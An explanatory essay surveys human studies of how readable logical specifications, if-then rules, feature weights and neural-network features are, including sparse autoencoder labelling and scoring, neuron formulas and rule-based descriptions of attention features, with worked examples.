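A person can understand each part of a formula and still not see what the whole permits. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical measurements and time limits to LTL. Some systems learn STL formulas from data. Under one such formula, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then v must be at least 3.31 throughout times 473 to 490; otherwise, y must be below 10.54 at some time from 473 to 491.

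The 62 participants looked at maps for a game of capture the flag. The blue team wins by reaching the flag and bringing it home while avoiding the red team, whose pieces don't move. Each map came with a formula that limited what blue could do. Participants had to decide whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan it allowed would win, whether it allowed some plan that loses, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

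An invented formula shows why this is hard:

eventually (blue at flag) and eventually (blue at home)

Most readers will picture blue going to the flag and coming back. But if blue starts at home, it satisfies the second condition immediately, so the formula also allows a losing plan in which blue walks to the flag and stays there. A safer formula is "eventually (blue at flag and eventually (blue at home))", which requires blue to return after the capture.

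On average, participants answered 45 per cent of questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33 per cent, but half of the formulas were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards "valid", and were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it.

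Each formula appeared in one of three formats: the raw symbols, an English version with indented lines, or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. This may be because readers can misread a formula in clear English the same way they misread the symbols, as with the invented formula, "Eventually blue is at the flag, and eventually blue is at home."

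People more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, tended to score slightly higher. The rank correlation between familiarity and score was 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in ranks. The researchers lowered some people's ratings of their own familiarity because a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

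The 13 participants with the most familiarity were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. This is worrying in people whose job is to catch errors, but it doesn't show that training makes people lose a sense of when they are right. Novices were more confident when they were right, but only by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and a group of 13 is too small to reveal a difference of that size.

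Siu and colleagues conclude that temporal logic specifications are not inherently interpretable. Their test was much harder than the comprehensibility test, in which people apply a rule to one case at a time. Greenman and colleagues asked about particular sequences, which is closer to the comprehensibility test. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers to those questions, they found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, partly because of the participants' training and partly because each question had two possible answers instead of three.

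Still, the harder test matters for learned rules, because a chemist who checks a rule before relying on it has to work out which compounds it would wrongly accept. Similarly, a poker player has to notice that the learned rule for one pair also accepts a full house. Researchers who call temporal logic interpretable have seldom tested either ability. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed it was interpretable. Three cited relevant work in the social sciences, and none tested its formulas on anyone but the authors.

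### Whether practice or better notation helps

Supporters of logical rules can reply that most of these participants were beginners, and that training, layout or tools would remove many of the errors. Earlier studies of the specification language Z, which Siu and colleagues summarise, partly support this reply. Years of experience was the best predictor of correct reading. Short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. In one class, students were right about symbols 89 per cent of the time, logical implications 79 per cent and incomplete operations 63 per cent.

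The studies of Z also suggest a drawback of public names. Computer scientists trained in Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a specification referred to real-world things. A familiar name may help readers guess what a rule means, and so discourage them from working through the logic.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested the reply directly in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, using a method that works well in classrooms. Their 55 participants judged ten formulas for a similar game, this time with only "valid" and "invalid" as answers. A control group just gave answers. Two other groups first had to draw plans that fitted the formula, either three winning plans before answering "valid" or one losing plan before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, a program also rejected any plan that broke the formula.

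| Group | Accuracy (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62 | 20 |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 66 | 36 |
| Drew plans, with feedback | 67 | 40 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.45), although people who drew plans spent about twice as long on the task. But with about 15 people per group, the results are compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of about 15 points from drawing plans with feedback. That group was also at a slight disadvantage, because anyone who gave up on drawing a plan got no credit even if their guess was right. The experiment took a single session, whereas most evidence for the classroom method comes from courses that last months.

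Without feedback, 34 per cent of the plans people drew broke the formula they were meant to satisfy, so many people were misreading the formulas as well as overlooking possibilities. For invalid formulas, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with plans that satisfied the formula. People who wrongly answered "valid" had often found real winning plans, while some who correctly answered "invalid" had drawn a losing plan that the formula ruled out. This group's accuracy therefore overstates how well it understood the formulas.

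The exercise may even have encouraged the old mistake, since three winning plans were enough to unlock the answer "valid". One participant used a better method, imagining a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues propose training people to look for such cases, or having software display them. A tool that produced a losing plan whenever one existed would remove much of the difficulty, though it would do so by taking over the part people find hard.

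Better notation can remove particular errors. Greenman and colleagues' students used a version of LTL in which *next* was called *after*. Some of them wrote "red after (not red)", as one might in English. The software treated the space before *after* as an implicit "and", and accepted a formula that meant something else. The following year the course called the operator *next_state*, which seems to have helped, and the maintainers of the modelling language Alloy agreed to stop treating such spaces as "and". But the other misconceptions do not depend on the operator's name, and the overall error rates in the table barely changed between the two groups of students.

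*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tool that gives learners practice on their own weak points. The tool starts with a correct formula, such as "always (engine → eventually headlight)", and creates wrong options by applying known misconceptions, such as deleting the *always*. If a learner keeps choosing the same kind of wrong option, the tutor explains the misconception and sets more questions about it. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23 per cent of them wrong. The most common misconception was leaving out an *always* or assuming one that wasn't there. It accounted for 29 per cent of the errors, though this share depends partly on which wrong options the tutor offers. These figures show that the misconceptions extend well beyond one university course, but finding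 out whether the tutor corrects them would require testing learners before and after they use it.

### Rules that people find plausible

If-then rules avoid most of these difficulties because they have no time operators or variables. Many researchers assume that people prefer short ones. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* tested this assumption in five experiments with 390 online workers in the United States, Britain and Canada, who gave 2,958 judgements. The rules were about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings and poisonous mushrooms.

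In the first experiment, workers saw a short rule and a longer one that covered about as many cases, and chose the more plausible. Here are two rules for mushrooms that a learner produced with different settings:

- If the odour is foul, the mushroom is poisonous.
- If the veil is white, the gills are close together, there are no bruises, there is one ring and the stalk is silky above the ring, the mushroom is poisonous.

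The first covers 2,160 of the poisonous mushrooms in the data and the second 2,192, and neither covers an edible one. The researchers correlated the difference in length with people's preferences, on a scale from −1 (shorter rules always preferred) to 1 (longer rules always preferred). The correlation was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities, both significant, and close to zero for traffic and films. So people favoured longer rules in two of the four subjects and shorter rules in none. The mushroom result comes from only ten pairs of rules, and the analysis treated 250 judgements by 84 people as independent, so the p-value overstates how certain the result is.

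The later experiments looked for the causes of such preferences. One possible cause is the conjunction fallacy. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, 85 per cent of people thought that a politically active woman called Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People may make this mistake partly because "and" is ambiguous. A party for "friends and colleagues" is open to friends who are not colleagues, but a rule about cities that are European capitals *and* Olympic hosts covers only cities that are both.

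To control for this, the researchers added questions to the entry quiz in which one rule had contradictory conditions and so could never apply. Among workers who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) but remained for mushrooms (0.28). The share of workers who failed the quiz rose from 11 to 31 per cent for cities and from 13 to 44 per cent for mushrooms. These failure rates may be better evidence about readability than the preferences are, because even though the rules were in plain English, a substantial minority of people apparently misunderstood "and" or didn't notice that two conditions were incompatible.

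People also paid too little attention to sample size. The researchers showed some workers how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule predicted bad ratings for English-language films and was right for 518 of 995 films, or 52 per cent. Another covered only English-language films from 2010 and was right for 29 of 55, or 53 per cent. The second percentage could easily be off by 13 points by chance, so the one-point difference is not evidence that the second rule is better. Across all the film rules, people preferred those with a higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24) and ignored the number of films each rule covered.

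People also tended to find a rule more plausible when one of its conditions looked relevant. The perceived relevance of a rule's most relevant condition correlated with the rule's plausibility at 0.31 for cities and 0.27 for mushrooms. This may help explain why people like long rules, which have more chances to include a convincing condition. The last experiment tested whether people prefer rules about things they recognise, and found no significant effect. It estimated how well known a thing was from links between Wikipedia articles, which may be too crude a measure.

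People judged how plausible these rules were without having to use them, for example to classify a mushroom. A person can find a rule convincing because one condition stands out, without knowing how the conditions combine. Misunderstanding can even make a rule seem more plausible, as when someone reads "and" as widening a group and so sees each extra condition as further support. Conversely, people rated as implausible the rule that a city with at least 18 bands and more than one airline founded in 2000 has a high quality of life, although anyone with the figures could apply it.

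The evidence for short rules is clearer when studies measure performance. The same paper summarises a 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, in which people who used larger models answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence. Huysmans and colleagues proposed a limit on how complex a model can be and still be useful, an idea close to the cognitive window. In another 2011 study, 100 students judged larger models *more* comprehensible when the subject was labour agreements, which they knew about, and less comprehensible when it was contact lenses, which they didn't. Domain experts may therefore want longer rules than novices do, but the students were giving opinions and did not have to use the models.

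### Rules against weights

The obvious alternative to a rule is a list of weights, which shows how strongly each property counts for or against an answer. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) reviews several earlier comparisons of the two, which disagree. In one, Anchors, which explains predictions with rules, helped people predict a model's answers more precisely and with less effort. In a broader comparison, LIME, which gives weights, helped more than rules did.

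In their own experiment, 340 participants tried to predict the answers of a small neural network that sorted wines or mushrooms into "Type 1" and "Type 2" using six properties. Some participants learned the network's behaviour from a decision tree, others from weights, and a third group from a mixture of both. A person using the tree might check in turn that the alcohol is above 11, the "vinegar taint" is below 0.56 and the sulphates are above 0.5, then answer Type 2. A person using the weights calculates a weighted sum of the six values, as a hidden unit does, and answers Type 2 if it is positive. In an earlier interview study, many people skipped the multiplication and just noted which properties had high values and whether their weights were positive or negative.

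Participants made 40 predictions, sometimes with the explanation in view and sometimes from memory. They then tried 40 times to reverse the network's answer by changing one property. The table shows success rates where rules and weights differed clearly.

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7 | 65.6 |
| Predict wines, from memory | 63.9 | 72.3 |
| Reverse the answer for a wine | 26.8 | 43.6 |

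Neither rules nor weights are better overall. People did well with rules on mushrooms, where the properties interact and the tree was slightly smaller. But when they had to remember the tree, accuracy with rules fell from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent for mushrooms and from 74.8 to 63.9 per cent for wines, while accuracy with weights did not fall significantly. To use a tree from memory, people need to recall the properties, their order and their thresholds. One person in the interviews remembered comparing a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. With weights, it often helps just to remember that alcohol counts towards Type 2.

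Even with the tree on the screen, people did not follow it perfectly. The researchers chose the cases so that the tree agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time. If people departed from the tree in a share e of cases, and did so regardless of whether it was right, their accuracy would be

0.9(1 − e) + 0.1e = 0.9 − 0.8e.

Accuracies of 78.7 and 74.8 per cent give e ≈ 0.14 and e ≈ 0.19, so people departed from a tree of at most three levels about once in every five to seven cases. Some departures may have been deliberate, since participants saw the network's real answers and could learn where the tree went wrong. But the researchers had already excluded 300 people, nearly as many as took part, for failing a simple comprehension check, so the general public would presumably do worse.

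The very low score for reversing an answer probably has a different cause. People with the tree tended to move a value just past the printed threshold. That would have worked if the tree had been making the decisions, but the network's real boundary was often somewhere else. People relied too exactly on the threshold because it was printed as a precise number. A system that classifies using the same rules it shows people would not have this problem.

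There is some evidence that domain experts prefer weights to rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* cites 1993 work by Igor Kononenko, whose medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred the output of a naive Bayes classifier, a simple probabilistic method, which showed a weight for every attribute, grouped by whether it counted for or against the diagnosis. This preference does not show whether they could also predict the classifier's output better.

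The weights in these comparisons are attached to named properties, such as alcohol or a patient's symptoms. People's success with them is therefore little evidence that they could read a neural network's unnamed units.

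## How well neural features can be read

The hidden units of a neural network don't have names, unlike the properties of the wines and mushrooms in that experiment. Researchers have to work out what a unit responds to, usually by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly. Sometimes these inputs share an obvious theme, such as dogs, and sometimes they are a mixture. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, inspected 128 neurons in a network that recognises scenes and judged that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

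### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature gets a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the activations x of a layer with n neurons as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

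where the f's are the directions of m features, m is much larger than n, and most of the strengths a are zero for any given input. Here is an invented case with three features and only two neurons:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| legal terms | 1 | 0 |
| DNA sequences | 0 | 1 |
| baseball | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 is active for legal terms and baseball, and neuron 2 is active for DNA and baseball. Neither neuron has a simple description, although each feature does.

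A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns x into a much longer list z, in which most entries are zero, and its decoder uses z to rebuild x:

z = max(0, Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

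loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using many features or strong ones, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a sparse autoencoder's decoder has the directions (1, 0) for legal terms, (0, 1) for DNA and (0.6, 0.8) for baseball. It can rebuild the input x = (0.6, 0.8) exactly from baseball at strength 1, or from legal terms at 0.6 and DNA at 0.8. The penalty is λ times the total strength, which is λ in the first case and 1.4λ in the second, so training favours baseball. An encoder unit that computes max(0, 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5) would detect baseball, since it gives 1 for baseball and 0 for legal terms or DNA alone.

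However, the penalty assumes that few features are active at once. A report of a trial decided by DNA evidence could produce the same activations, (0.6, 0.8), by combining the other two features, but the autoencoder would register baseball instead.

Real dictionaries of features are far larger, which is possible because a sparse autoencoder limits how many features are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Each activation in that layer has 2,304 numbers, and the autoencoders used between 80 and 320 features at a time.

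### Writing a label and scoring it

A set of 73,728 features is too large to label by hand, so researchers have language models do it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 read the 40 passages that activated a feature most strongly and wrote an explanation of the feature. To score the explanation, a model used it to judge 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. In the detection version of this test, the judge decides whether anything in the passage activates the feature. In the fuzzing version, the judge sees some words highlighted and decides whether those words activate it. Labelling and scoring 540 features cost about $50, including $45 for scoring.

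In an example with invented numbers, a language model labels a feature "legal terms". The judge then receives the label and 20 new passages, 10 that activate the feature and 10 that don't. It says that the label fits 9 of the passages that activate the feature and 3 of those that don't. It is right about 9 + 7 = 16 of the 20 passages, for a score of 0.8. Guessing would give 0.5.

Muggleton and colleagues asked the same kind of question about clauses, testing whether a reader who has studied a description can classify new cases correctly. Here, though, the reader is a language model, and the right answers come from the network rather than the description, so a low score can mean that the description is hard to apply or that it is false.

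The score also depends on the feature being active in half of the passages. Suppose it is active in only one in a thousand. Out of a million passages, the same judge would accept as fitting the label 900 of the 1,000 in which the feature is active and 299,700 in which it is inactive. The feature would therefore be inactive in 99.7 per cent of the accepted passages.

Some evidence suggests that language models judge labels much as people do. In *RouterInterp* (2026), two people and a language model sorted the same examples, and the model agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with each other. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers rated explanations of 40 features without seeing the system's own scores. One agreed with the system's pass or fail decisions on 38 features, and the other on 37. Both studies are small, and the second measured whether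 explanations seemed plausible to specialists, not whether they let anyone predict the feature.

### High scores from random numbers

Current scores look good. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. Its neurons scored 0.866 in a test like the one above, against 0.565 for a small ordinary model and 0.667 for an ordinary model with equally wide layers. The features of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders scored 0.90. These results all come from small research models or open ones. Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on much larger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, though both are now old.

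But a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of several language models with random numbers, then trained autoencoders on the randomized models. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those for the trained models, especially when the models were large. The test can still produce low scores, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced the representations of the input words with noise.

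The features of the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. A feature active only on the word "court" is easy to read, and its label may well be accurate, so its high score can be correct without showing that the network has learned anything. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words in later layers, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the label scores didn't reflect the difference.

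Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the network. These autoencoders scored 0.87 on labels, close to the normal 0.90. One version was less random than it sounds, because its feature directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. That still allows a similarity of 0.6 with some learned direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning.

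Their test on artificial data is stronger evidence, because the true features were known. They generated activations from 3,200 feature directions in 100 dimensions, with some features much more common than others. Three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, although their reconstructions captured 71 per cent of the variation in the data. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, while one of the others recovered only 3 of the 3,200. Autoencoders can evidently recover the true features in some conditions, but a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that they have done so.

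The scoring software can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. For features of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, the software had highlighted an average of 1.9 words or word pieces in passages that activated the feature and 3.6 in passages that did not. A rule that only counted highlights, and was given the number in the inactive passages, was right 96.9 per cent of the time, counting both kinds of passage equally. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8 per cent of the time. They don't seem to have used the number of highlights, and Chen found no evidence that published rankings of features are wrong, but a score is poor evidence about a label if a rule that only counts highlights can beat it.

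Chen also ran a cleaner test on passages cut at random points, in which a model used a feature's label to predict how active the feature would be at each word. The predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when the label was correct, and 0.013 when the label belonged to another feature. The correct labels therefore help predict activations, but they account for only about 11 per cent of the variation.

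### A vocabulary that changes

Someone who learned to read a whole dictionary of features might have to start again with the next one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. When the autoencoders had 131,000 features and were trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

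*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports later, more encouraging findings. Features that reappeared in other training runs carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features mattered little individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. As groups, though, they spanned similar regions of the space in each run, even though the individual features differed.

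Clauses that use predicates from the background knowledge are easier to compare across runs than neural features, because *short* and *has_car* mean the same in every run. Latent predicates are harder to compare because their names can change. A second run might call "parent of" latent7 instead of latent1, but one can still unfold both definitions and check whether they match. With two neural features, one can only measure how similar they are.

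### Predicting a unit from pictures

Researchers tested people on neural units before they tested them on labels. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants images that strongly or weakly activated a unit in GoogLeNet, an image classifier, and asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Participants were right 92 per cent of the time when the examples were photographs and 82 per cent when they were synthetic images that software had optimised to activate the unit. Guessing would score 50 per cent. In a follow-up with 23 people, those who knew this kind of network did no better than those who didn't.

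These figures are impressive for units without names or definitions, but the researchers had made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from opposite extremes of the unit's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the test on 767 units in nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses. People scored about 80 per cent on every network when the examples were photographs, and newer, larger networks were no easier to read than GoogLeNet. Scores dropped sharply when the new photographs came from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top, and with synthetic examples they fell nearly to chance. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most strongly, but had a much poorer idea of how it responds to other images.

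Labels for features in language models have the same weakness. In 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported that labels scored significantly lower on random text than on a mixture that included the text that activated the feature most strongly.

People can also beat chance on the two-photograph task without examples of what strongly activates a unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* by replacing those examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about it. Chance was 50 per cent, but people scored 60.0 per cent on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent on ViT-B/32. They could still reject whichever photograph looked like the weakly activating examples.

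Zimmermann and colleagues found ResNet-50 slightly easier to read than ViT-B/32, by 83 per cent to 80. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's own baseline, 60 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 for ViT-B/32, and conclude that the order reverses. This conclusion depends on how one corrects the scores. If people answered correctly whenever they understood a unit, and otherwise scored at the baseline by elimination, then they understood nearly the same share of cases for both networks: (83 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 57.5 per cent for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6)/(100 − 53.6) = 56.9 per cent for ViT-B/32.

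To close the loophole, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two photographs. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models and analysed answers from 377 people. Participants studied nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps showing where it was active, and one synthetic image. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click scored 50 if the feature's activity there was average for the photograph, and 100 if it was the highest. The median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a model trained on labelled photographs.

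People can evidently find many of these features in new pictures, but part of their success may not depend on understanding the features. The researchers picked features that mattered for recognising the object in some photograph, so a participant who always clicked on the main object might do well.

Other participants described features in their own words, and CLIP, a vision-language model, scored how well each description matched the images that activated the feature most strongly. The median scores for the six models ranged from 0.253 to 0.274, compared with an average of 0.19 for unrelated images and descriptions and highest scores of about 0.35. People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features scored lowest for clicking and second lowest for descriptions.

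### A human trial of written labels

None of these people used a label that somebody else had written, though a domain expert would usually have to. Many earlier trials of labels showed people the images that most strongly activated a neuron and asked whether the label fitted. A label such as "animal" would pass that test for a neuron that responds only to dogs, because every dog is an animal and the test doesn't include images of other animals, such as cats.

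Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, designed a stricter test. Online workers marked which of 15 photographs fitted a neuron's label, and the researchers compared these marks with the neuron's activations over its whole range. They tested five labelling methods on 200 neurons, 100 in each of two image classifiers, giving 1,000 neuron-label pairs.

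This is close to the comprehensibility test, scored against the network's behaviour, and the results were poor. Based on the workers' marks alone, labels from the best method correlated with activations at 0.18 in one classifier and 0.15 in the other. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation.

The workers' marking errors explain some of this. They misjudged about 13 per cent of photographs, which matters a great deal for rare concepts. If one photograph in a hundred shows a lizard, a worker with that error rate will wrongly mark about 15 photographs as showing one for every lizard photograph marked correctly. But replacing the workers with a vision-language model raised the best method's correlations only to 0.24 and 0.30, so most of the problem probably comes from poor labels, or from neurons that no short label fits.

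The best method chose a concept from a fixed list to fit the neuron's whole range of activations. The two methods that used language models to write free-form descriptions of the images that activated the neuron most strongly scored about 0.12 on average. Those language models are old, and a current one would surely write better descriptions, but it would still be limited if it were given only those images.

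Oikarinen and colleagues expect labels to work better on sparse autoencoder features than on raw neurons. This is plausible, but their trial didn't include any autoencoder features. Larger trials would be slow. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), 21 people named two autoencoder features, one for bare branches and one for water, and then predicted their activity on new images. The two features took them 25 minutes on average.

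### Logical formulas for neurons

Since clauses have exact truth conditions and neurons don't come with any, one could try to supply a neuron with a logical description. Mu and Andreas did this in 2020. They used photographs in which people had marked every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue", and searched for a combination of concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that matched the pixels where a neuron was most active. The overlap score, called intersection over union, is

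IoU = (pixels where the neuron is active and the formula is true) / (pixels where at least one of these holds)

It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) includes a small example with six pixels and three concepts. The names and the last two rows below are additions to that example.

| | Pixel 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overlap |
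|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| green | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| hedge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| grass | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| green AND hedge | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (grass AND NOT green) OR hedge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

In the last row, grass that isn't green covers only pixel 3, and adding the hedge brings in pixels 1, 2 and 4. The neuron is active on three of these four pixels and nowhere else, so the overlap is 3/4.

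The two formulas are easy to read and have similar scores, but neither is exactly right, and they would give a reader quite different ideas of the neuron. One is about green hedges, and the other is about hedges of any colour or dried-out grass.

The better formula is also harder to find. Mu and Andreas built long formulas from short ones, keeping the ten best at each step. In this example, a search that kept only the three best pairs would discard "grass AND NOT green", because its overlap on its own is only 1/3. La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. They found that, where concepts overlap, 10 to 40 per cent of the formulas from the older kind of search were not the best available.

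Even the best formulas fit real neurons loosely. Mu and Andreas found an average overlap of 0.059 with single concepts and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. So even with the longer formulas, on average about nine-tenths of the pixels that satisfied the formula or activated the neuron did only one of the two. For neuron 106, the best single concept was "bullring", with an overlap of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields and railings raised this to 0.17. The longer formula is more accurate but harder to remember and apply. These figures cover only the top 0.5 per cent of each neuron's activations.

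People then simplify the formulas further. In a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Mu and Andreas call neuron 870 "gender-sensitive" and explain that it is active when the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not. The printed formula also mentions eating, dancing and the word "woman", and it only loosely approximates the neuron, with an overlap of 0.123. The label "gender-sensitive" leaves out even more than the explanation does.

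A relational feature always matches its clause, because the system computes the feature's value by checking the clause. An overlap score between the two would therefore be 1 on any data.

The formulas are also less expressive than clauses. They apply to one pixel at a time, so "green AND hedge" correctly requires both concepts at the same place, much as a shared variable does in a clause. But the formulas can't relate one place to another, and Mu and Andreas left relations such as *above* and *below* for later work.

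Loose formulas can still be useful. Mu and Andreas changed the networks' predictions by adding words or pieces of images named in their formulas. They also found that the sentence network was less accurate when its more easily described neurons were active (a correlation of −0.60). Simple formulas fitted those neurons well because the neurons encoded crude shortcuts, such as treating "sleeping" as a sign of contradiction. In the scene network the correlation was positive (0.31), so a neuron's readability doesn't show whether it helps or harms the predictions.

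### Rules over features

More recent work applies rules to the features themselves. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derived rules from the weights of GPT-2 small. Their subject was attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different places in a text. One feature in the first layer is active on the word "then" when "If" appears earlier. The researchers write such a rule as

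[If] … [then] → feature

Other rules suppress a feature. In the paper's illustration, a Canadian city followed by "speaks" promotes "English", but Montreal followed by "speaks" suppresses it. Someone looking at the strongest examples would see Toronto and Vancouver and have no reason to suspect an exception, because examples of an active feature can't show what switches it off. Rules have an advantage over labels because they can include these exceptions. The exceptions also seem to be common, although the paper variously gives their frequency as over a quarter, over a third and a majority of features, perhaps because it counts different sets of features.

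Most features needed around 100 rules of the first kind for a good description, and the rules fitted less well in later layers. Ai and colleagues found that even a game rule with seven clauses was too much for people to learn from. The rules for features refer directly to words only in the first layer. In later layers, they refer to other features, which need descriptions of their own.

NeSyViT, a system described in the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), uses logical rules to classify images. It removes the last layer of an image classifier, trains a new layer whose units are either on or off, and learns the rules over those units. Software then names each unit after the concept it overlaps most. One of the resulting rules labels an image as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. The rule would also label a photograph of a forest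 as a bathroom, unless an earlier rule in the list had already classified it.

The system classifies by exactly that rule, but the word "refrigerator" in it is an approximation, because it stands for a unit whose activations only partly overlap with refrigerators. Concept Induction, a related method, describes neurons using a class hierarchy derived from Wikipedia and then checks the descriptions on new images. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) notes that such descriptions identify the objects a neuron responds to but not the visual properties that cause the response.

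### Where nobody has supplied the predicates

Neural features are often a poor substitute for clauses where clauses are available, but a photograph or a page of prose may offer nothing to build clauses from. Michalski's trains came with facts about cars, roofs and loads because he had drawn them that way, whereas a photograph is only a grid of pixels. *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) observes that systems that learn rules from images work well on artificial scenes but are often of limited use elsewhere, because they need predefined predicates and special-purpose object detectors. Mu and Andreas's method has a similar limit because it requires images in which the regions are already marked, as *CoSy* (2024) points out.

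Neural networks don't need a vocabulary chosen for them, and they can form concepts that the available labels don't cover. One neuron that Mu and Andreas studied had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The formula is baffling, but the images show that the neuron detects vertical rails, for which the data had no label. A system that had to build its clauses from the same labels could only have approximated this concept with a similar list. Nearly a third of the neurons that Mu and Andreas considered meaningful had a clear visual theme that their formulas did not convey.

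The best argument for neural features is that they can help people discover unknown concepts. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders for this task, which suits them because a person can check a surprising feature afterwards and name it. Some of their faults also matter less for discovery. For example, a dictionary of features that changes between training runs is a poor reference, but it can still contain a previously unknown concept.

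The argument may weaken as vision-language models improve, because they can supply predicates for ordinary photographs. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) proposes having such a model answer simple questions about a scene and using ILP to combine the answers into rules. Asking the model about a complicated concept in one step can be unreliable. The paper contrasts this approach with IVNTR, a robot-planning system in which neural networks learn what newly invented predicates mean. IVNTR's developers admit that the physical meaning of those predicates is hard to interpret.

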